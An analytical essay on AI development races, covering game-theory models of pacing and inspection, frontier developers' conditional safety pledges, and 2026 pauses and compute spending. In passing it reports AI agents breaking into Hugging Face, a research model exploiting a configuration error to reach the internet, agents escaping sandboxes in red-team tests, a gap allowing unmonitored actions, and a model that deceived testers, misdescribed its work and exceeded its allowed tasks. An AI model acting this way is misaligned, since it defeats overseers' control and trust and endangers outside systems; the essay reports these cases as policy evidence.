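These results also depend on stops being permanent. If a company can resume, an earlier report that it halted doesn't show that it is still halted. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could lead firms to stop earlier, but could also keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise stop. They also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped. In that case, a higher level of danger can prolong the race, because firms that are already likely to lose everything have less to protect. Firms then have a reason to stop only if the danger increases as capability grows.

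### When knowing more makes a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion about openness. They calculated the risk in their race under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to two teams. The top row uses the earlier example, with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5. In the other row, the teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and capabilities range from 0 to 2, so skill matters more than cutting corners.

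| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities up to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because no team can tell that it is weak or that the race is close, so none has a special reason to take extra risks. No company is that ignorant about itself, although Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI researchers come close, since they don't know how hard powerful AI is to build. The more practical question is whether companies should learn about each other. That knowledge makes the race safer in the top row, but more dangerous when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

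The leader reacts so strongly because the smallest advantage guarantees victory in this model. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a lead instead improves the odds by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. As an illustration, suppose the chance of winning follows the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)), where m measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.05 then gives a 52% chance when m is 2, 73% when m is 20, and almost 100% when m is 200. Armstrong and colleagues' model corresponds to an infinite m.

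A preliminary 2022 version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes two opposing effects of revealing capabilities. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. Sharing information is more dangerous than keeping it private only when the race is highly decisive. In a less decisive race, a laggard has a better chance of winning, which adds risk because laggards are more reckless. But cutting corners also helps less, and when capabilities are public, most rivals respond by spending more on safety, while only those that are nearly level still have much reason to cut corners.

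The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. For plausible parameter values, the race becomes riskier when more of the danger comes from the losers, partly because each side leaves safety to the others.

Not knowing a rival's progress can keep a dangerous race going. According to the draft, the physicist Edward Teller feared an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations. The government continued, partly because it didn't know how much progress Germany had made.

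The models disagree about openness mainly because the information is about different things, and because only some of them let a rival respond to it:

| Model | What the firms learn | Can they respond to each other over time? | Effect of better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is, when any lead wins | No | Often more danger |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How capable each side is, when a lead improves the odds | No | Often less danger, unless the race is very decisive |
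| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Whether the rival has started racing | Yes | Easier pacing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Whether the rival has stopped | Yes, by stopping for good | Easier or harder stopping, depending on trust |

Quick news of a breach makes cheating unprofitable when firms can respond to it. If they choose their safety level only once, nobody can punish a breach, so information can't deter one. It may therefore be safer to report whether a company is keeping to a limit than to publish a ranking of everyone's unreleased models. But it is hard to report one without revealing the other under the pacing plan, in which the follower races and the leader waits for it, because the firms have to know who is ahead to know whether each is doing its part.

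We don't know how decisive the AI race is. In Gan's model, even a developer with a year's head start is far from certain to win. If recursive self-improvement made small leads permanent, the race would be much more like the one Armstrong and colleagues feared, and publishing how close the companies are would be riskier.

### How inspection exposes secrets

A firm may refuse inspection even if it intends to keep its promise. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring is the main reason states have very rarely agreed to limit arms, even though negotiating could often save them the cost of arming. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to show that the state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. For example, an inspector who counts missiles may also learn where they are, which would help an enemy destroy them.

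A deal is possible only if one side can safely allow as much inspection as the other needs to be reassured. Otherwise, both sides may want the limit and still not get it. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides may arm, which is closer to the situation of AI developers.

Their theory is about states, but companies face a similar trade-off:

| What an agreement might limit | What an inspector would have to see | What a rival could gain from a leak |
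|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Data centers and purchase records | Fairly little, since large sites are already visible |
| Computing power used for training | Records of what the chips are doing | The volume of customer business and the timing of the next model |
| Capability of unreleased models | The models or their test results | Knowledge of how close the race is, and perhaps outputs on which to train its own model |
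| Research speed | Experiments, code and internal discussions | The ideas themselves |

Inspecting the parts of AI development that outsiders find hardest to observe tends to expose the most valuable secrets. Even a short report can reveal a lot, just as OpenAI's release of o1 confirmed that its approach worked. Chips are easier to inspect, but in Gan's model chip purchases reveal little about research speed, so limiting them may leave much of the race unrestricted.

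A leak to a hostile government also poses a different danger from a leak to a rival company. A company can't bomb a data center, so it would mostly use the information to catch up. A hostile government might use it to plan sabotage, which makes inspection harder between America and China than between two American companies.

Even good inspection can't create an agreement by itself. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that adversaries must first be open to a deal, and that each wants the best terms for itself as well as the shared benefits of cooperation. An AI company that is ahead might want to freeze everyone's position, while its rival would want time to catch up.

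### What an embedded evaluator can and cannot see

An embedded evaluator eases the trade-off because it can study a company's internal models and tell others only whether the company is keeping to a limit, so a rival never has to see the company's secrets. The company has to trust the evaluator not to leak its ideas, and the rival has to trust that the evaluator is competent and doesn't depend too much on the company's goodwill.

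An evaluator with an employee's access should be able to see which unreleased models exist, how they perform on tests, whether a large training run is under way, and whether staff follow the safety procedures that outsiders can only read about. This could reveal a secret acceleration well before the developer releases a new model.

But many employees don't know everything their company is doing, so an evaluator with the same access could miss a project restricted to a small group, or computing power that the company rents elsewhere. The evaluator also couldn't be certain from files and meetings what executives would do if a rival pulled ahead. To find out who is leading the race, evaluators at several companies would have to run the same tests and compare the results.

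A model's capability is hard to measure even when the evaluator can use the model freely. Clark reports that the startup Intology built software around Anthropic's Opus 5 that raised the model's score from 34.1% to 44.7% on PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI can improve another AI model. An evaluator testing Opus 5 without this software would have scored it about a quarter lower. A company could make similar progress by improving its internal tools without changing the underlying model.

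An evaluator also has to report to someone who can act on the findings. If its reports went only to the host, or came out after the model's release, rivals would learn of a breach no sooner than before. Prompt reports would shorten the lag in the pacing model. An evaluator who had watched the host during an earlier pause could also tell rivals whether the host had really stopped work, which would help them judge whether it would stop again.

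## What the leading developers pledged and did

The main written pledges are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In all three, rivals' conduct affects how careful the company has to be, which makes part of each policy something close to a strategy in a game. Some of the rules require the company to be more careful if a rival is careful, while others allow it to relax if a rival is careless.

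### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would no longer be able to study safety. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". The new policy includes safety recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

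*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, gives another justification for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could force the company to add costly safeguards or even pause.

These are the main rules about rivals:

| Company | If this happens | What the company will or may do | Limit or release |
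|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make the same argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, delaying if necessary | The delay ends when Anthropic reaches their standard |
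| Anthropic | A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic need not delay anything |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Relax its own requirements | OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | Judge that releasing its own model adds little risk | Google makes the judgment itself |

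Anthropic's rules leave a gap when several companies are a few months apart and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead that would require it to delay, and it doesn't have to delay to match the careful companies because not every competitor is safe. If Amodei is right about how close the American companies are, this may be the normal situation.

Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead resembles the leader's part in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, where the leader waits for its rival to catch up. In their worked example, waiting was worthwhile only if both firms paced after the rival caught up. Anthropic's promise lapses at that point, unless the company has strong evidence that all relevant competitors are safe.

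Anthropic also defined "highly capable" narrowly. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as the company would normally expect in two. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed progress by a similar amount. The promises to delay may therefore take effect late, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

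Both of Anthropic's promises to delay also apply only if it has enough evidence about its rivals, and it acknowledges that it often won't. Secrecy between companies therefore tends to leave Anthropic free to continue. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI or Google could supply that evidence, and the pledge, which now binds Anthropic very little, might then bind it much more.

OpenAI's rule, announced in April 2025, has a trigger that is easier to observe because it is a public release. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and judge that relaxing its rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. If every careful developer adopted the clause, one careless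 developer could lead the rest to lower their safeguards toward its own standard, though not below it.

The clause may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but was rewriting it by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In the current version of its safety framework, dated April 17, 2026, Google writes that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." In an earlier version, it warned more bluntly that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google also considers which other models are already available when it decides whether a release is acceptable. This is reasonable for a single decision, since a second dangerous model may add little to the danger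 of the first. But five companies could each release a poorly protected model, and each could truthfully say that its own added little danger given the other four.

Google's framework also requires a model's weights to be secure enough before further development or external release, but it requires adequate safeguards against misuse only before external release. It therefore restrains public release more than research speed. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but criticizes it for relying on Google's own judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

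### What happened in 2026

The companies' acts of restraint and their new releases often came within days of each other. OpenAI's autumn dates below come from the list of announcements on its *Safety* page.

| 2026 | Steps toward restraint | Releases and advances in the same weeks |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 to September 3 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, and Anthropic a pause of several weeks | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run and launches GPT-6 Astra |
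| September 6 to 12 | OpenAI's chief scientist warns against scaling at full speed, and Amodei calls for pacing | OpenAI announces an "automated research intern" and a proof from a stronger, unreleased model |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days, and six companies sign a White House accord | OpenAI and Anthropic launch cheaper models on September 22 |
| October | METR and Redwood Research report on weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards | OpenAI publishes safety documents for updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna and for GPT-6.1 Terra |
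| November | Anthropic reports a delay of at least six weeks, and OpenAI says it is pacing | OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber |

In July, two months before Amodei's essay, employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. But the summer's pauses had more immediate triggers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, and on August 7 OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's critical level for cyber capabilities.

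OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that was meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*, and launched Astra six days later. Anthropic wrote on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

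Amodei's September 12 essay proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but left the pace of progress to agreements that did not yet exist. Altman and Musk endorsed the plan, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause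 over security concerns*.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, a delay of 22 days, twice the length of the pause. Rivals relying on public statements could have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in effect. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that this kind of lag can make cooperation harder.

The companies had promised embedded evaluators, but it is unclear whether either has put a permanent one in place. A pilot review of OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year gives some idea of what such evaluators could find. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*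 (2026).

There is little evidence that the developers actually slowed down. The clearest case is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, though outsiders can't check its length. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, described the company as pacing development and release, and mentioned its paused training and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies were describing their own conduct, which is different from accepting a limit on what they would do next.

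In Gan's model, at the rate of safety progress he assumes, 11 extra days of research would reduce the danger at every later stage by about 3%, and six weeks by about 11%. Those reductions are useful but small compared with the 64% from a full year. The comparison also somewhat overstates the value of the September pause, because OpenAI used it mainly to fix security problems.

Releases did not noticeably slow. Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count reported by NDTV, and the main American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants. Many of these releases were small updates, so the count is weak evidence of how fast the strongest models were improving, but it suggests that competition for customers had not eased.

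### Why auditing safety may leave speed unchanged

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories say only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

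In Gan's model, such an accord does not slow the race because it leaves the reward for speed unchanged. The threshold for a racing firm to accept a month's delay stays at 8.25%, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

Suppose that audits persuade every firm to put more computing power into safety research. AI becomes less dangerous, so a month's delay removes less danger than before and is no longer worth its cost to the firm. The firms respond by doing more capability research. Gan calculates these results for three racing firms:

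| Computing power for safety | Capability research by racing firms | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points. Judging from Gan's results for more productive safety research, the chance would have fallen by about 29 points if firms had kept their research share at 50%. Going faster therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

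Audits could also make safety research more productive without giving it more computing power. If researchers learned 25% more from each month of safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%, provided firms kept the same speed. But racing firms would raise their research share to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

The model probably exaggerates this response. In the bottom row of the table, safety and capability research use all of a firm's computing power, leaving none for customers. A real company needs revenue, so some of the extra computing power for safety would have to come from capability research. Stricter monitoring would then slow development a little, even without a speed limit.

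Gan's model also treats safety as a share of computing power, so it doesn't measure how well oversight works when, for example, an auditor might find a specific danger and persuade a board to stop a training run. The accord's auditors could make restraint easier to sustain if they quickly told rivals when a company broke an agreed limit. But the accord sets no such limit and doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

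### Four explanations of public restraint

A company can slow down for several reasons at once, and the same announcement often fits all of them. The reasons do differ in what else the company should do:

| Explanation | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Belief in the danger | Accept real costs when it finds a danger, even if rivals don't follow |
| Reassurance of rivals | Make its restraint easy to check, report changes quickly, and respond when rivals hold back |
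| A wish for common rules | Support binding rules for everyone, itself included, but avoid strict limits on itself alone |
| Commercial advantage | Cut back on what customers won't pay for and keep selling the rest |

#### Belief in the danger

Many people inside the companies believe the danger is real. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios reported that his colleague Jacob Coxon said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to the race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Giving up a job is better evidence of belief than a speech, but Coxon's decision doesn't show what the chief executives believe.

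OpenAI's September pause also fits this explanation. It began with an incident, ended after repairs, and did not depend on what any rival did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. Over a year, this overhead could reduce OpenAI's output more than an 11-day pause, which takes up 3% of the year, depending on how much of the company's work it affects.

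However, a company worried mainly about lawsuits or its reputation might also have paused training. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, which gave it practical reasons to stop and fix the problem. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had expressed a broader worry that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Fixing holes in a sandbox, the restricted environment in which a model runs, doesn't solve alignment, but OpenAI resumed training anyway. Its conduct is therefore better evidence that it believed in specific dangers than that it was willing to wait until the general problem was solved.

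#### Reassurance of rivals

The exchange over embedded evaluators is the best evidence of reassurance between developers. Anthropic committed first and OpenAI promised to match it, as two players in an assurance game might. Embedded evaluators would also reveal unreleased capability and research speed, which rivals find hardest to observe.

But reassuring rivals also requires prompt disclosure, and OpenAI took three weeks to announce that it had resumed training. Its September announcement about a stronger unreleased model revealed some of its hidden capability, but was more likely to alarm rivals than to calm them. A company that mainly wanted to reassure others would have explained what it planned to do with its lead.

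Anthropic says in its policy that it wants to give "legible demonstrations" that it takes safety seriously, and that it hopes conditional commitments will help avoid a race to the bottom. But Anthropic judges from its own reading of the evidence whether each condition is met, so a rival that held back could not be sure Anthropic would consider its restraint sufficient.

#### A wish for common rules

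In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita thinks the companies' public calls for regulation may not be purely public-spirited, because a common rule frees firms from the pressure to cut safety so they can keep up.

Gan's formulas show how strong this motive could be for a firm that cares only about profit. In his main example, each firm's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as large under the common rule as in a race, even after discounting profits because they arrive later. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the rule still raises the payoff by about 19%.

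Anthropic's policy fits this explanation closely. The company declines to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own and says the best way to implement them is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. In his essay, Amodei likewise made the pace of development depend on coordination.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, said that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that wanted to escape competitive pressure should welcome an audit that its rivals also had to undergo. OpenAI might object to a particular bill, or to rules that apply in only one state, but its resistance is still evidence against a general wish for binding rules. The accord is weak evidence either way, because it has no penalties and the companies risked little by signing it.

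#### Commercial advantage

Customers have been slow to use the models they already have. The National cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. In a Stanford survey, 88% of organizations said they used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, but use of AI agents remained below 10% in almost every business function. Companies that are still learning to use existing models could benefit from them for years, so they might hardly notice if frontier development slowed.

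Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that a developer could make more money by selling the models it already has, which would improve its accounts before a stock listing. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and she says most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. Chris Selland, who teaches entrepreneurship, likewise thinks developers should advance only as fast as the market can absorb their models.

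This explanation predicts the pattern of releases quite well. On September 22, two days into its training pause, OpenAI launched a cheaper model, and it kept updating its products through October and November. The explanation accounts less well for the timing of the pauses. Customers were already slow to adopt AI before the summer of 2026, but OpenAI paused after security incidents. Preparations for a listing could still have made those incidents more worrying, since investors dislike the risk of scandal.

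Developers' heaviest users may also matter more than their average customers. PYMNTS cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI developers' revenue from companies. If these users want the strongest model available, a developer that slows down could lose its most valuable customers. Minyang Jiang, an executive at the lender Credibly, similarly said that pulling back would give an advantage to competitors that didn't.

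### Is coordinated restraint a cartel?

Critics of the September proposals suspect that safety is a justification for something like a cartel, in which companies agree to sell less so that they can charge more. Mikhailov says that a slowdown would invite regulation of open-weight and Chinese models, which are undercutting the American developers' prices. Karen Webster, the head of PYMNTS, argues that hastily written rules would favor the companies already ahead. Palihapitiya similarly complains that Amodei's essay would concentrate power in Anthropic's hands.

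Anthropic's policy partly addresses these critics' concerns, though the company did not write it as a reply to them. Anthropic wants outsiders, not the developers themselves, to decide whose safety arguments are good enough, and it wants those outsiders to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. That would reduce the risk that leading companies write rules to keep out start-ups. It wouldn't satisfy an open-weight developer with a model near the frontier, because such a developer can't control how people use the model after downloading it.

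In Gan's model, a slowdown initially gives customers more computing power, unlike an ordinary cartel, which would reduce what they can buy. Racing firms devote 50% of their computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. If they halved their capability research, customers would get 70%. However, customers would also wait longer for better models, and Gan doesn't model prices, so his results can't show whether customers would be better off.

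Yet Gan defines his common rule as the research share that maximizes the firms' joint profits, so a profit-seeking cartel would choose the same rule. In his main example, this rule also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. So the critics could be right about the companies' motives but wrong to oppose the slowdown. A rule that served the public might be stricter or looser, because firms in the model ignore both the benefits to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

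American antitrust law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan notes that, under Justice Department guidance, a "rule of reason" applies to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, which means weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A law firm he cites says the accord's promise of regular meetings between the companies may still raise antitrust concerns. He argues for separating agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. The price war between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that the two companies had no effective agreement on prices, at least in 2026.

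## What they kept building: computing power and unreleased models

OpenAI's spending surged in the second half of 2026, while it was pausing training and holding back a model. By December the company was on track to burn $45 billion in cash that year and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Much of this money pays for the computing power needed to train models and run them for customers.

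A developer can hold computing power or an unreleased model in reserve and use it to advance quickly later. Such a reserve is the closest thing in AI to a weapons stockpile. A developer with a large one can pause for a few months and then make up much of the lost ground, so its rivals need to know what it is building as well as whether it has paused.

### Contracts for computing power

OpenAI has contracts with several cloud companies, usually for five to eight years. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, puts its agreement with Oracle at about $300 billion, with Microsoft at $250 billion and with Amazon at $138 billion. The cloud companies deliver the capacity in batches, and OpenAI's costs build up as the sites open. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports an estimate that, if everything goes to plan, the contracts OpenAI has disclosed will cost it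 $614 billion through 2030, and annual spending will peak at $184 billion in 2031. Delays and canceled projects could reduce the total.

OpenAI's own projections are higher. In February 2026, it gave investors a compute spending target of about $600 billion. By July, it had raised its projection for spending through 2030 to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. In September, Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported a figure of $856 billion from a presentation to investors.

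The presentation with the $856 billion figure dates from July, before Amodei's essay. These numbers therefore show that OpenAI planned a larger build-up during the first half of the year, but not whether it raised its plans after endorsing a slowdown. In the same presentation, OpenAI lowered its cash-burn forecast to $278 billion, so it presumably expected customers to pay for much of the extra computing power.

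In November, Democrats won the midterm elections after prominent candidates had promised tighter scrutiny of data centers. This gave OpenAI an easy excuse to build less, but its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said it would press ahead, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. She cited customer demand and said the business had grown 70% in a single quarter.

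A shortage of money may restrain OpenAI more than its pledges do. It had wanted to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn but cut the target to $15–20 billion as investors became more worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Friar disputed that the company had scaled back its ambitions. The first $11 billion, which arrived by November 6, would cover about three months of cash burn at the 2026 rate. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it was not about to run out of money, but it can't pay for its plans through 2030 without much more income or investment.

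According to Bloomberg Opinion, OpenAI and Anthropic together are expected to spend $1.3 trillion on data centers, chips and computing power through 2030. If that total includes either of OpenAI's July figures, Anthropic's share is roughly $450 billion to $550 billion. Anthropic has also added capacity that its rival xAI couldn't use. Second Thoughts reported in the second quarter of 2026 that xAI was handing over Colossus 1, one of its two giant data centers, to Anthropic.

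### Models kept from the public

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On September 28, it said it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had shown more deceptive behavior in tests than its predecessor and had sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do without checking first.

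Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. But an agent that exceeds its instructions can also do harm inside the company, where it may have access to code and computing power. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the company's infrastructure that summer. Such risks weaken the case for a lower bar for internal use, even if staff can watch the model closely.

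Moon (2026) is headlined *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, whereas Rai calls the release shelved. Either way, a company can keep a model it decides not to sell. Its staff can study the model, use it in their own research, or return to its base model (the version from before later training shaped its behavior) and train that differently.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. In OpenAI's own evaluations, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, according to Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first public OpenAI model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The next day,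 OpenAI published the statement in which it described itself as pacing development and release.

GPT-6.2 may have grown out of the shelved model, in which case OpenAI used the seven weeks for repairs. Otherwise, the company already had another strong model on the way when it shelved GPT-6.1. Customers who had expected a new flagship in October waited less than seven weeks longer than planned. OpenAI gave up some sales, and its stated reason had nothing to do with rivals, so the case is decent evidence that the company was cautious about a particular model, though it gives little reason to think its research slowed down.

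A developer can also release a model only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Similarly, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it at first limited the model to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A restricted release gives defenders time to prepare. It also makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on the new model's outputs, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead might do the same.

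An unreleased model could be a more valuable reserve than chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that AI models speed up research as they improve, so that the same computing power supports research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. His formulas imply that in the fifteenth month of a full-speed takeoff, a company using its newest model would do research about 2.5 times as fast as with its model from nine months earlier. To get the same gain from chips alone, it would need about six times as much computing power. If the tenfold assumption is even roughly right, withholding a model from customers does little to slow a company that still uses the model for research. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project that addresses this by allowing developers to use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

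### Why a developer builds while it holds back

The simplest reason to keep building during a pause is that data centers take much longer to build than a pause lasts. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, while its spending under disclosed contracts would peak in 2031. If a company canceled its data center projects every time it paused training, it would struggle to finish any. Continued construction during a short pause is therefore almost no evidence for or against the pause's sincerity.

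During a longer slowdown, a company may want extra capacity as an option in case rivals start racing. Suppose the capacity costs 2. If rivals race, it is worth 10, because by then it would be too late to build. If they don't, it is worth nothing. The company should build it if the chance of a race is above 20%. If customers rent the capacity in the meantime and cover 1.5 of the cost, that threshold falls to 5%.

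This helps explain how sincere restraint and a build-up can go together. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, a leader should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to pace. The company in the option example should keep building unless it is at least 95% sure there will be no race. The examples use different invented payoffs, but they show that a company with moderate trust in its rivals can have good reason both to slow its research and to buy more chips.

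Capacity can also deter a rival from breaking a pause. Suppose responding to a breach is worth 3 to a company but requires a data center that costs 3 to build and 1 to run. Before the data center is built, a response would cost 4, more than it is worth, so the rival could cheat without much fear. Once the company has built it, a response costs only 1, and the rival should expect one. Economists call this commitment. Spending the money in advance makes the threat believable, which pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires.

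Computing capacity deters rivals only if they can see it and its owner can't easily get the money back. Data centers are fairly visible. In November, to reduce local opposition, OpenAI promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials about future sites and to give residents access to construction plans, which Anthropic can also read. An unreleased model can deter rivals only once they know it exists. It is less certain that a data center's owner can't recover the money, since the transfer of Colossus 1 shows that a developer can pass unwanted capacity on to somebody else.

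The data center in the example also makes it easier for its owner to break the pause first. As in the security dilemma, a rival that fears this may start building too.

The public explanations fit the option to race later better than they fit deterrence. According to Hess, OpenAI raised its spending plans to give its models an edge while companies were competing intensely for computing power. That is a reaction to rivals, whereas Friar cited customer demand in November. Both explanations could be true of the same data centers, because a company can rent out the capacity it wants for a future race.

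### How growing capacity weakens a pause

Computing power in Gan's model doubles every six months. Research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so a company's research capacity doubles every year. We can work out how much a slowdown delays the end of the 18-month takeoff period by adding up research capacity over time:

1. If research capacity starts at 1 and doubles every year, the total up to month T is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. At month 18 this is 1.83, so that is how much the company needs to finish.
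2. If the company halves its research share, its capacity falls by a factor of √2. It therefore needs 2^(T/12) − 1 to reach 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, which happens after 22.1 months.
3. If the company stops research for the first 12 months, its capacity is already 2 when it starts again. It then needs 2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83, so it finishes after 23.2 months.

Better models also speed up research, but they do so at the same stages of development in all three cases, so we can leave them out of the comparison. Gan gives the figure of 22.1 months for a halved research share. The result for a full pause follows from the same equation, though it isn't in his paper.

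A company that does no capability research for a year but keeps adding computing power finishes 18 months' work only 5.2 months late. It resumes with four times as much computing power and does the work in 11.2 months. If it had also stopped adding computing power, the delay would have been the full 12 months.

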